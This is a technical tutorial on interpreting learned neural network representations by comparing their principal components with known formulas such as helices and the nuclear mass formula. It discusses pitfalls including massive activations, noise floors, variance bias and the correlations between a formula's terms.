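# Interpreting Learned Neural Representations by Comparing Their Principal Components with Known Parametric Models

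## Learned vectors, principal components and parametric models

A neural network represents each input, such as a word, a photograph or a pair of whole numbers, as a vector, which is an ordered list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training adjusts the network to improve its outputs, but nobody decides what the entries of those vectors should mean. To interpret them, researchers commonly use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They plot the vectors along those directions and compare the plot with a known formula, such as the equation of a circle or helix, or a term from a physical law. When the two match, they often conclude that the network has learned the formula.

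People interpret learned representations for two rather different reasons. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish interpreting an algorithm, which means finding out how the network arrives at its answers, from gaining scientific understanding of the phenomenon it models. Researchers with the second aim use the trained network to study the data. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) puts their question as "What can the model tell us about the data?"

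### Where the vectors come from

For example, Kitouni and colleagues trained a neural network to predict properties of atomic nuclei, especially the binding energy, which is the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart into separate protons and neutrons. The network takes as input a proton number Z (1 to 118), a neutron number N (0 to 178) and a label for the property to predict. The data cover 3363 nuclei.

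The network has a lookup table with one vector for each proton number Z and another table for the neutron numbers. It uses Z only to select a vector, not as a quantity, so 26 and 27 start out as unrelated labels. A learned vector that represents a discrete input is called an embedding. Training sets the values of the embeddings, so if those of 26 and 27 end up close together, it is because of training.

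Later layers combine the embeddings and transform the result repeatedly. The vectors at these intermediate stages are called hidden activations. A linear map turns the vector at the last hidden layer, or penultimate layer, into the prediction, so each entry contributes to the answer with a fixed weight. "Representation" covers all of these, and means the vector of numbers that a network holds for an input at a given layer. In the proton table, each item is a value of Z, which gives 118 vectors, while in the penultimate layer each item is a nucleus.

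Language models are mostly transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token. Every layer adds its output to that vector. In the notation of Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, the vector for token i after layer l is

h_i^l = h_i^(l−1) + a_i^l + m_i^l

where a is the output of the attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and m is the output of a small network that works on one token at a time. The running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, and they draw a consequence that matters here. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to compensate,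 and the model would behave exactly as before. So the seventeenth entry of a residual-stream vector has no special claim to mean anything. A direction that mixes many entries is just as good a candidate, which is one reason to look for directions in the first place.

### Principal component analysis

Stack the vectors into a matrix X with one row per item and one column per dimension. Subtract from each column its mean, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin. Then factor the matrix by singular value decomposition, which exists for any matrix:

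X = U S V^T

The columns of V are the principal components, which are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The columns of U are also orthonormal. S is diagonal and holds the nonnegative singular values s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ …. Multiplying both sides of X = USVᵀ on the right by V gives XV = US, so each row of US lists one item's coordinates along the components, called its scores. With n items, the variance along component k is s_k²/n, and its share of the total, the explained variance, is s_k² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values.

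Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, equivalently describes PCA as a greedy procedure that finds the direction in which the data vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all those already found, until no dimensions remain. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, divide by n − 1 where Shlens divides by n, which changes the variances but not each component's share of the total. They also use "principal component" for the column of scores, whereas Shlens uses it for the direction. Kitouni and colleagues, who project embeddings "onto" components, also mean the direction, and that sense fits best here.

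The leading q components give the closest q-dimensional approximation to the data, measured by the sum of squared distances, so a plot of the first two is the best two-dimensional picture by that measure. Flipping the sign of a column of V and the matching column of U leaves X unchanged, so whether a score rises or falls with Z is arbitrary. If two singular values are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane spanned by their components fit the data equally well. If the values are nearly equal, the axes are unique, but a slight change in the data can rotate them substantially.

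Rotating the whole space, on the other hand, leaves the scores unchanged, even though the same kind of rotation makes individual entries of the residual stream meaningless. Replacing X with XQ, where Q is a rotation, changes V but not U or S.

PCA ranks directions by variance, which measures how much the vectors differ along a direction but not how much that difference matters to the output. Shlens lists the idea that high variance indicates importance among the method's assumptions and calls it sometimes incorrect. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers on the leading components of each layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier. In the latter half of the network, the components needed for 90% of the best accuracy carried only 20% to 40% of the variance. In earlier layers, a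 linear classifier kept improving as they added low-variance components.

### Four vectors by hand

Suppose a network has learned the vectors (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, −1), (−2, 0, 1) and (0, −2, −1) for the numbers 0 to 3. Each coordinate has mean zero across the four vectors. The products of any two different coordinates also sum to zero, so the coordinates are uncorrelated and the three coordinate axes can serve as principal components. The squares of the coordinates sum to 8, 8 and 4. Dividing by four gives variances of 2, 2 and 1, or 40%, 40% and 20% of the total variance.

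| Number | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 1, axes turned 45° | Score 2, axes turned 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1.41 | −1.41 |

On a plot of score 1 against score 2, the four numbers lie a quarter turn apart on a circle of radius 2. A fifth number that continued the pattern would land on 0, so the circle has period 4. For a number a, scores 1 and 2 are 2cos(2πa/4) and 2sin(2πa/4). Score 3 is cos(2πa/2), which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones.

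The leading two variances are equal, so software could equally return the axes in the last two columns. Someone who looked only at component 1 would then see 0 and 1 on one side and 2 and 3 on the other, and might report that the network separates small numbers from large. With the original axes, the same person would report that component 1 separates 0 from 2 but not 1 from 3. Both reports describe the same circle, because the data determine the plane and the arrangement of points within it but not the individual axes.

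PCA alone does not produce this reading. Shlens describes a passenger on a Ferris wheel, whose position depends on a single angle. PCA fails to recover the angle because no weighted sum of horizontal and vertical position equals it. In the four-vector case, PCA likewise outputs a pair of scores, and the researcher interprets them as an angle that advances by 90 degrees per number.

### Parametric models

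The components PCA finds depend on the dataset, and Jolliffe and Cadima contrast them with basis functions fixed in advance. PCA's definition does not involve circles or any other shape. A parametric model is instead a formula of fixed form with a few adjustable numbers, known before anyone examined the network.

Nuclear physics has a famous one, the semi-empirical mass formula of 1935. With A = N + Z, it gives the binding energy as

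E = a_V A − a_S A^(2/3) − a_C (Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a_A (N − Z)²/A + δ(N, Z)

The terms represent the volume of the nucleus, its surface, the electrical repulsion between protons, the imbalance between neutrons and protons, and a pairing effect whose sign depends on whether N and Z are even or odd. The formula is a complicated function of Z and N but is linear in its coefficients, so doubling a_S doubles the surface term. The model is a weighted sum of known functions, such as A and A^(2/3), which are called basis functions. Ordinary linear regression finds the best weights in one step, and they are unique unless some basis functions duplicate others.

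A helix is harder to fit. A point a on it has coordinates r cos(2πa/T + φ), r sin(2πa/T + φ) and pa, with radius r, period T, phase φ and a rise p per step. Because the period appears inside the cosine and sine, no weighted sum of a few fixed functions covers every possible T. Fitting the curve therefore requires a search from a starting guess, which can end at a wrong period. Kitouni and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to the spiral they saw in their nuclear embeddings.

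Much of the difficulty disappears if someone fixes T beforehand. Then

r cos(2πa/T + φ) = (r cos φ) cos(2πa/T) − (r sin φ) sin(2πa/T)

and the right-hand side is a weighted sum of two known functions. The unknown phase has become a pair of ordinary weights. A sine and cosine of one period make a Fourier component, and a curve with one linear term and one or more Fourier components is a generalized helix. The price is that the periods now come from a person. If that person chose them after inspecting the same vectors, they are fitted parameters too, whatever the regression output lists.

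### Two directions of comparison

One can start from the components and look for known terms that match them. Kitouni and colleagues took the scores of all nuclei along each penultimate-layer component, evaluated each term of the known physics at the same values of N and Z, and computed the cosine similarity between the two lists (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when the lists are proportional). This does not require predicting which term will match which component. However, PCA makes scores along different components uncorrelated, whereas the terms of a physical law may be correlated. For example, A^(2/3) increases with A, so PCA cannot return each of them as a separate component, even from a network that computes both exactly.

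The other direction starts from the formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the residual stream for a number a as

h_a = C B(a)^T, with B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T_1), sin(2πa/T_1), …, cos(2πa/T_k), sin(2πa/T_k)]

and used regression to find C, which holds one column of weights for each basis function. The basis functions can now overlap, and they need not line up with any principal component. In the four-vector example, B(a) = [cos(2πa/4), sin(2πa/4), cos(2πa/2)] fits perfectly, with C a diagonal matrix of 2, 2 and 1. The perfection is worth nothing. Those three functions plus a constant can reproduce any four vectors whatever, random ones included. Kantamneni and Tegmark had 100 numbers and at most nine basis functions, so a close fit was not automatic in their case.

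Regression can only find what someone has put into B. Wetzel and colleagues say it is usually easy to verify whether a network has learned a concept one already has in mind, but usually very difficult to discover a new concept without any initial idea. Starting from the components is closer to discovery, though less so than it seems, because they must still be matched to a known formula.

### Resemblance, encoding and use

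"The network has learned a circle" can mean three things, each stronger than the last and each requiring its own evidence. We can distinguish them by supposing that the four-vector network's task is to determine whether a number is even, and that its next layer computes the answer from the third coordinate alone.

Resemblance is the claim that the components look like the model. The evidence for it is a measured fit between the scores and the formula that is closer than the fit from a null model, which generates data without the structure. The toy network's circle fits its formula exactly, but it has only four points, so data from a null model could easily fit exactly too.

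Encoding is the claim that one can recover the parametric model's quantities from the representation. The evidence for it is a simple readout that is fitted on some items and gives the right values for others. Harley and colleagues fitted such readouts for image classes on training images and scored them on test images. From the fifth of the network's eight blocks onwards, these classifiers matched the network's accuracy with ten components or fewer. A quantity can be encoded even if no single component resembles it. In the toy network, scores 1 and 2 on the original axes add up to 2, 2, −2 and −2, so their sum shows whether a number is below 2, although neither score alone looks like a step. However, the researcher constructs the readout, so its success does not show whether any later layer extracts the same quantity.

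Only intervention can support the claim that the network uses those quantities in its computation. Ablation means removing a direction or subspace from the representation and measuring the change in output. The toy network can no longer tell even numbers from odd ones when component 3 is removed, whereas its answers stay the same without components 1 and 2, even though those two account for 80% of the variance and contain the circle.

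Activation patching means replacing a representation in one run of a model with one from another run, or with a fitted version. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a language model a sum a′ + b, replaced the vector for a′ with the helix they had fitted for a, and measured how far the output moved towards a + b. They repeated the test with the whole original vector and with an equal number of principal components. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the full helix did better than the principal components on addition and came close to the whole vector. The principal components did better than the helix on three of five other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5. Evidence that a network uses a fitted formula for one task therefore does not show that it uses the same formula for another.

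## Choosing the vectors and the number of components

PCA produces components from any matrix, even one filled with random numbers. What the components can show depends on choices the researcher makes beforehand: which layer to read, which items to feed in and in what contexts, how to treat the mean and scale, and how many components to keep.

### The layer

An embedding table is the simplest source of vectors, because context doesn't affect its rows. But it is the layer farthest from the output, and it cannot contain anything the network computes only by combining inputs. In language models, a number that the tokenizer splits into several tokens also has no row of its own. If the table's explained variances look like those of random vectors while a later layer shows clear structure, the later layer is the better source.

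Middle layers are worth reading because they hold results the network has computed from several inputs. But nonlinear layers follow, so a direction alone is not enough to predict how a change along it will affect the output.

Only the penultimate layer has a linear map to the output. Suppose the output is y = w·h + b, for a hidden vector h and a fixed weight vector w. Scores on different components are uncorrelated, so the variance of the output splits exactly:

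Var(y) = Σ_k λ_k (w·v_k)²

Here v_k is component k and λ_k is its variance. A component with variance 50 and w·v_k = 0.1 contributes 0.5, while one with variance 5 and w·v_k = 1 contributes 5, ten times as much with a tenth of the variance. Transformers nearly match this setup. In the Llama design, as described in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), a normalization step rescales every final vector to the same length before the linear map, so the equation holds only for the rescaled vectors.

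Training arranges the penultimate layer around the answers, which is a drawback when interpreting its components. Harley and colleagues found that three different classifiers performed almost identically from the fifth block of ResNet-18 onwards, which they took as a sign that the vectors had collapsed towards their class means. A PCA plot of such a layer mostly shows the class labels. A regression network has a similar problem. If the output w·h closely matches the binding energy of a nucleus, some directions in h must add up to the binding energy, so a component that resembles the largest term of the binding energy is less surprising in h than in the embedding table.

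The same properties can also rank in opposite orders, by variance explained, at two layers of one network. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained transformers to classify strings of nested brackets. At the end of the encoder, the part that reads the string, the maximum nesting depth explained the most variance. Just before the output, the type of the first bracket, which was the simplest property, explained the most. A paper that reports "the leading component" therefore needs to name the layer.

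### The items and their range

PCA describes only how its input rows differ, because subtracting the mean removes anything they all share. In the four-vector example, PCA on 0 and 2 alone would lose the third coordinate, which separates even from odd, because it equals 1 for both. If the items span less than one period, a circle appears as an arc, which is hard to tell from a slightly bent line. A very wide range can mix items that the network handles differently, as with the break at 100 in GPT-J's number vectors. The first component then usually splits the items into two groups, such as short and long numbers, with little order inside either group.

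The choice of items can also create a component. Among the known nuclei, N rises with Z, so total size varies much more than neutron excess. A component that follows A = N + Z therefore partly reflects which nuclei are on the list. Rarely seen items can also distort the plot. Sun and colleagues found a few tokens, mainly rare characters, whose embeddings were still close to their initial values, probably because training had seldom updated them. Such items lie off any curve that the others form. Colouring the points by how often each item occurred in training makes this easy to check.

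Researchers studying language models often use templates to choose their items. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) wrote sentences with one slot for an age, temperature, day or colour. PCA on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B showed smooth curved shapes, with the days in a cycle and the colours on a paraboloid. A template is a reasonable way to isolate a concept, but it also guarantees that the concept accounts for most of the variance. High explained variance therefore shows little about how prominent that concept is when the model processes ordinary text.

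When the vectors are not selected, the first few principal components can miss information that the activations encode. *Fresh in memory* (2025) tested whether a language model's activations encode which of two fine-tuning stages data came from. A linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the activations, could tell the stages apart. In a PCA of all the test activations, however, the first component explained under 7% of the variance, and the two groups overlapped completely on a plot of the first two components.

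### Averaging over contexts

Outside the embedding table, a word has a different vector in every sentence. A researcher can use the same sentence for every word or average each word's vectors over many sentences. Using one sentence leaves open whether the result holds in others. Averaging over m independent contexts divides the variance due to context by m and leaves the variance due to the word unchanged. Suppose the word accounts for 1 unit of variance and the context for 9. The word's share is 10% in the raw vectors and 91% after averaging over 90 contexts. Explained variances from averaged and unaveraged vectors are therefore not comparable, and components that explain most of the variance in the averages may explain little of the variance in the layer's raw vectors.

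Averaging can also produce a position that no vector occupies. For example, "May" is both a month and a verb, so the mean of its vectors falls somewhere between the two uses. Plotting the individual vectors on the axes found from the averages will then show two clusters instead of one around the mean.

Feeding in each word by itself can produce misleading vectors. Sun and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary of seven Llama and Qwen models and found that over 98% of tokens develop extreme values when they come first in the input. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors of the affected tokens point in nearly the same direction.

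### Centring, scaling and very large dimensions

Centring matters because, without it, the first component tends to point from the origin towards the average vector and describes what the items have in common. Whether to scale is less clear. Standardization divides each entry by its standard deviation, which stops a few high-variance entries from determining the components, and Harley and colleagues did this before their PCA. But it also treats each entry as a meaningful unit, so rotating the space can change the scores, and it enlarges entries that hardly vary. Running the analysis both ways takes little extra work, and a shape that appears in only one version needs an explanation.

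In transformers, whether to standardize the vectors' entries can decide the whole result. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined four language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and found a few "rogue dimensions", entries with means far from zero and very high variance. In one layer of XLNet, a single entry out of 768 supplied more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. In layer 11 of BERT, the original similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the similarities computed after removing one entry. When they set each entry to zero and measured how far the model's word predictions moved, the entries that dominated similarity were not the ones that affected the predictions most. Standardizing the entries made similarities between vectors agree better with human judgements of word similarity.

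Researchers now call the extreme cases massive activations. These values are several orders of magnitude larger than the rest and appear in a few entries for a few tokens, mostly the first token and punctuation. Sun and colleagues traced them through Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Block 4 adds the huge values to the residual stream and block 62 cancels them, so the middle layers are affected.

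Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one such token is enough to create a dominant direction. Let M be its squared length, R the summed squared lengths of all the other tokens, and α the share of R that lies along the giant token's direction. The largest squared singular value is the most that any single direction can capture. The giant token's own direction captures M + αR, so

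s_1² ≥ M + αR

Their theorem concerns uncentred vectors, but subtracting the mean barely reduces the dominance of a single very long vector. If one of 100 token vectors is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, its direction accounts for at least 99.99% of the summed squares. Centring removes only a hundredth of the long vector's squared length, because it is only one of 100 vectors. If all 100 tokens had the same long vector, centring would remove it entirely.

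In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured centred data from the middle layer of ten models and found that the first component still held between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance. Leaving out the first position of each text cut the figure for Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%, but the figure for Qwen-2.5-7B stayed at 99.7%, so dropping the first token does not solve the problem in every model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar difference within the Gemma family. Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models show massive activations only when the input starts with the special beginning-of-sequence token, while the Gemma-3 models have smaller ones even without it.

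By 2026 the origin of these values was fairly well understood. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they emerge in one layer across model families, and Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that one entry in the input to a feed-forward block controls whether they appear. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520 by adding a second normalization step to each block, with no loss in prediction quality. Models with the standard design still have these values, so researchers analysing existing models must deal with them.

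These very large activations serve a purpose in the model. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented them from forming in Llama 3 8B, attention heads no longer concentrated on the first token. But their values are nearly the same for every affected token, so they carry almost no information about the item. It is therefore legitimate to remove their direction from the analysis, even where removing it from the running model would do damage. A first component with most of the variance, and a plot with nearly all points in one clump and a few very far away, suggest that these activations are affecting the analysis. A matrix that contains only number words from the middle of sentences should mostly avoid the problem, because those tokens don't usually have such large activations.

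### How many components to keep

A common rule keeps enough components to reach a fixed share of the variance. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) counts the components needed to reach a threshold near 100%, such as 98%, and uses that count as the number of dimensions the model occupies. The rule is easy to report, but it can keep too few components or too many. If the data contain a massive activation, one component can pass a 90% threshold without carrying any information about the items. With 100 random vectors in 1,024 dimensions, the same threshold keeps roughly 80 components, all of them noise. Harley and colleagues also object to the 90% rule because their classifiers needed far less of the variance in the later blocks.

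A better starting point is a noise floor, which is how large the leading components would be if the vectors had no structure. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, estimates this by simulation. The analyst shuffles each column of the matrix independently, which preserves the values in every column but destroys any relation between columns, then runs PCA on the shuffled matrix and records the variance each component explains. After repeating this a few hundred times, the analyst keeps the first real component if it explains more variance than, say, 95% of the first components from the shuffled matrices. The analyst then tests the second component against the shuffled second components, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

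For independent entries of equal variance, a formula replaces the simulation. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out in 1967 how the variances of random data spread around their average. For n vectors in p dimensions, with entries of variance σ², the largest singular value comes out near σ(√n + √p), and the summed squares of all entries near npσ². The largest noise component therefore carries a share of about

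(√n + √p)² / (np) = (1/√n + 1/√p)²

For 100 vectors in 1,024 dimensions, this is 42²/102,400, or 1.7%. An average component has about 1% of the variance, and chance makes the largest (1 + 10/32)² = 1.72 times the average. Centring removes one dimension, so the table uses n − 1 instead of n.

| Items | Dimensions | Average noise component | Largest noise component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4,096 | 16.7% | 18.0% |
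| 12 | 4,096 | 9.1% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 1,024 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 3,363 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.24% |

The first row matters because plots of weekdays are popular. Seven centred vectors have at most six principal components, so the first two must carry at least a third of the variance even if the vectors are random. The formula also fails for very small examples. It gives 116% for the four vectors in three dimensions, even without the correction for centring.

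A dominant direction distorts these comparisons. If the first component explains 99% of the variance, a real second component that explains half of the remainder has only 0.5% of the total, well below a floor of 1.7%. One should remove the first component and recompute the floor for the remainder. The two methods also disagree when one entry has a huge variance. The resulting component exceeds the Marchenko-Pastur edge, because the formula assumes equal variances, but it does not stand out from the shuffled data, which have an equally dominant component because shuffling preserves the entry's variance.

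Passing this test means little, because the null model assumes that items are independent and real items are not. The vectors for 26 and 27, for example, may be alike because the two numbers occur in similar contexts. Any gradual change in the vectors from one number to the next will rise far above the floor even if no formula produces it, so smooth data need their own null models. Random vectors approximate an embedding table before training reasonably well, but they don't approximate later layers, because an untrained network already passes on structure from its inputs. Harley and colleagues cite earlier work in which the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance followed the same pattern across layers in trained and untrained networks. Running the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the network is therefore a more demanding control than using random vectors.

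Researchers can use the floor to decide which components not to interpret, but it does not determine a single right number to keep. It is also unwise to keep one of two components with nearly equal variances and drop the other. In the four-vector example, this would keep only one of the circle's two dimensions.

### Variance is not importance

The simplest experiment by Lampinen and colleagues in 2024 shows most clearly that variance is a poor guide to importance. They trained a small four-layer network with 32 binary inputs to compute two properties through separate outputs. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining inputs were noise, and the two properties were statistically independent. The trained network computed both perfectly on examples it had not seen.

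To measure how strongly the penultimate layer represents a property, they predicted the layer's vectors from the property by linear regression and took the share of variance explained. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy property explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. On a plot of the first two components, the points form two clusters according to the easy property, and the hard one has no visible influence. Someone who had only that plot would conclude that the network computes only the easy property.

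With only the first two components, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy property, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one. In networks trained on more easy properties, the hard one moved to still later components. Yet the network also depends on the 5%, since shifting the vectors along the hard property's direction flipped its output for that property on every test item without changing its outputs for the easy one.

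Part of the imbalance comes from learning order. The network learns the easy property almost immediately, and that property's share of the variance keeps growing long afterwards, especially while the network is learning the hard one. Training on the hard property first only narrowed the gap. Complexity seems to account for the rest, because a network can compute a nonlinear property in several ways. For example, it can build "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and the two produce different intermediate patterns. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained hard properties first and also counted the variance explained by any pattern of the relevant inputs.

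Other causes have even less to do with what the network computes. Properties present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers that produced several labels in sequence, earlier labels took up more variance just before the output. The direction of the bias also varies. With moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the common optimizer Adam produced a slight bias towards the hard property. Residual image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. So a researcher cannot correct for the bias by assuming that it always exaggerates the simple property.

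Similarity measures have the same problem. Representational similarity analysis computes the distances between all pairs of items in each of two networks and correlates the two sets of distances. In the 2024 experiments, two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even could be less similar to each other by this measure than either was to a network that computed only simple properties. Cosine distance and Euclidean distance gave much the same result.

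Variance does measure something real, as the 2025 paper acknowledges. A strongly represented property takes a larger disturbance to flip, and classifiers trained on top of the network are biased towards it. But a large component isn't necessarily what the network mainly computes.

### Correcting for the bias

Whitening divides every score by its component's standard deviation, giving all components equal variance. This stops the easy property from dominating distances, but it also amplifies noise. In the two-output network, at most two directions of the penultimate layer can affect the answers, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, yet whitening gives all the others the same variance. The problem is worse when there are fewer items than dimensions. Whitening all 99 components of 100 items, for example, puts every pair of items at exactly the same distance, which erases the shape of the representation.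 Whitening therefore requires either many more items than dimensions or first removing the components below the noise floor.

Supervised methods avoid ranking directions by variance. They regress the vectors on a known quantity, or train a probe to predict it, and can find signals that PCA misses, as in *Fresh in memory*. However, a probe's success may not depend on the network's training. In the experiment with the easy and hard properties, a linear probe could read the easy one from the penultimate layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so supervised methods also need the untrained copy as a control.

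The most direct remedy is to rank components by their effect on the output. In the penultimate layer, the equation for Var(y) gives this ranking exactly, without extra computation. In other layers, ranking them requires intervening on each component. One difficulty is that interventions do not remove the bias in choosing what to test. If PCA supplies the candidates, a low-variance direction may never be tested. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from the behaviour instead, by listing everything the network can do and checking whether the directions found so far account for all of it. This would expose the gap in the small network, since the easy direction cannot explain the correct odd-or-even answers, but nobody has such a list for a large language model.

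### When another method gives a different answer

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated, and the directions need not be perpendicular. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared ICA with PCA on an artificial layer of edge detectors that differed in frequency, angle and phase. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, while ICA recovered all three. In the first layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, ICA found all seven properties that the researchers expected and PCA found five. The researchers judged the matches by eye and warned that people notice the changes they hope to see.

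ICA is less suitable for circles. In the plane of scores 1 and 2 from the four-vector example, it would choose the axes turned by 45°, because the scores along those axes are independent, with all four combinations of plus and minus occurring equally often. This would settle the tie that PCA leaves open, but the researcher would then report two separate on-off features instead of a circle. If many points covered the circle evenly, every rotation would satisfy ICA's criterion equally well, so the choice of axes would be arbitrary.

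A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction, or feature, corresponds to one concept. Bhalla and colleagues tested whether such dictionaries capture curved structures, meaning that a small fixed group of features spans the whole curve, or tile them, meaning that different features cover different stretches. In tests on artificial data built from known circles, helices and other shapes, capture worked best when the number of active features was near the number of shapes mixed into each vector.

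None of the five types of autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B captured the curves compactly. The features that best reconstructed a curve far outnumbered the dimensions it occupies. Individual features responded to particular days of the week. Among the features for years, some responded to a decade and others to a final digit, so the latter became active once every ten years. The features jointly preserve the shape of a helix, but a researcher who looked for it in any single feature would miss it. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions did not recover the curves, but grouping them by which ones are active together worked better.

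This favours PCA for comparisons with a circle or helix, but Bhalla and colleagues applied PCA to sentences in which little varied except the concept, while the autoencoders had to cover general text. In an unselected sample, PCA would not have separated days from colours, ages and everything else.

Large variances are also a problem for autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct their input accurately and therefore mainly capture whatever varies most. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. When they removed the first component before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose to between 73% and 99.5%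 in the affected models.

Interpreting single neurons requires no decomposition. It makes more sense inside a feed-forward layer, where the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, than in the residual stream, whose entries one could rotate freely. But individual units also show the variance bias. In the network with the easy and hard properties, most units responded to the easy one, and even the units that carried information about the hard one usually varied more with the easy one. Labelling each unit by the property it responds to most would have assigned almost no units to the hard property, even though the network computed it perfectly.

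## Measuring agreement between components and a known formula

A plot can suggest that components match a formula, but it does not measure how closely they match. Kitouni and colleagues list the lack of quantitative metrics for interpretability as a limitation of their study. The several existing measures of agreement can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network, largely because the terms of a formula are often similar to one another.

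### Two terms that a network stores exactly

In the nuclear mass formula, the volume term is proportional to the mass number A and the surface term to A^(2/3). For nuclei with A = 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250, the correlation between the two lists is

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² Σ(y_i − ȳ)²) = 3,244 / √(25,000 × 423.3) = 0.997

Suppose a network stores both terms without error along perpendicular directions, with each term scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The principal components are then the sum and difference of the terms, each divided by √2, with variances 1 + r and 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the terms.

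| A | A^(2/3) | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.57 | −2.07 | −0.07 |
| 100 | 21.54 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| 150 | 28.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 34.20 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| 250 | 39.69 | 1.94 | −0.06 |

The network stores both the volume term and the surface term exactly, but someone matching components to terms one at a time would report that it has learned only the volume term. Component 1 accounts for 99.86% of the variance and correlates at 0.999 with both terms. Component 2 accounts for 0.14%, and its correlations with the two terms are −0.04 and 0.04. Its scores rise and then fall, which neither term does.

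Scores on different components are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations of any one term with all the components add up to at most 1. If one component matches A perfectly, its squared correlation with A^(2/3) is 0.9944. That leaves 0.0056 for the other components, so none of them can have a correlation with A^(2/3) above √0.0056, or about 0.075. If two components instead match the two terms equally well, each can have a correlation of at most 0.73 with its own term.

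Real candidate terms overlap just as badly. *Correlation Testing for Nuclear Density Functional Theory* (Bertolli, 2012) reports a correlation of 0.99 between N² − Z² and NZ over about 2,000 nuclei, although the two terms represent different interactions between particles. Bertolli tested about 200 candidate terms for a mass formula, counting a correlation above 0.5 with an existing term as high. About 85% of the candidates had high correlations and reduced the fitting error by less than 50 keV, and 20% did not reduce it at all. *The DNA of nuclear models* (Richardson, Trifinopoulos and Williams, 2025) attributes the lack of an agreed improvement on the mass formula partly to this overlap, since many proposed functions of Z and N are nearly indistinguishable over the small region where measurements exist.

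In 2008 the physicist Michael Kirson studied how the terms of the mass formula influence one another. He found the pairing and shell corrections to be largely independent of the rest, according to *The tightly bound nuclei in the liquid drop model* (Sree Harsha, 2017). A component could therefore match either correction on its own. Computing the correlations among the terms takes seconds and needs no network, so it makes sense to do this first to see which one-to-one matches are possible.

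### One component against one term

Correlation is the right measure when the term has little in common with the formula's other terms and the component's variance is well separated from its neighbours'. Kitouni and colleagues used cosine similarity instead, which has the same form but does not subtract the means. The difference matters. The cosine between A and the constant list (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) is

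750 / (370.8 × 2.236) = 0.90

although a constant contains no information about A. Any two lists of positive numbers have a positive cosine, so cosine without centring exaggerates agreement.

Centring only one of the lists causes the opposite error. PCA scores normally have mean zero, while a raw physical term usually does not. The cosine then equals the correlation multiplied by √(Σ(y_i − ȳ)² / Σy_i²), which is 0.43 for A and 0.32 for A^(2/3). Because these two terms are almost perfectly correlated, even a component identical to the centred surface term, A^(2/3), would have a higher cosine with A, and a search for the best match would wrongly pick A. The same factor favours terms that average close to zero, such as pairing. Subtracting the mean from both lists turns the cosine into a correlation and removes both problems.

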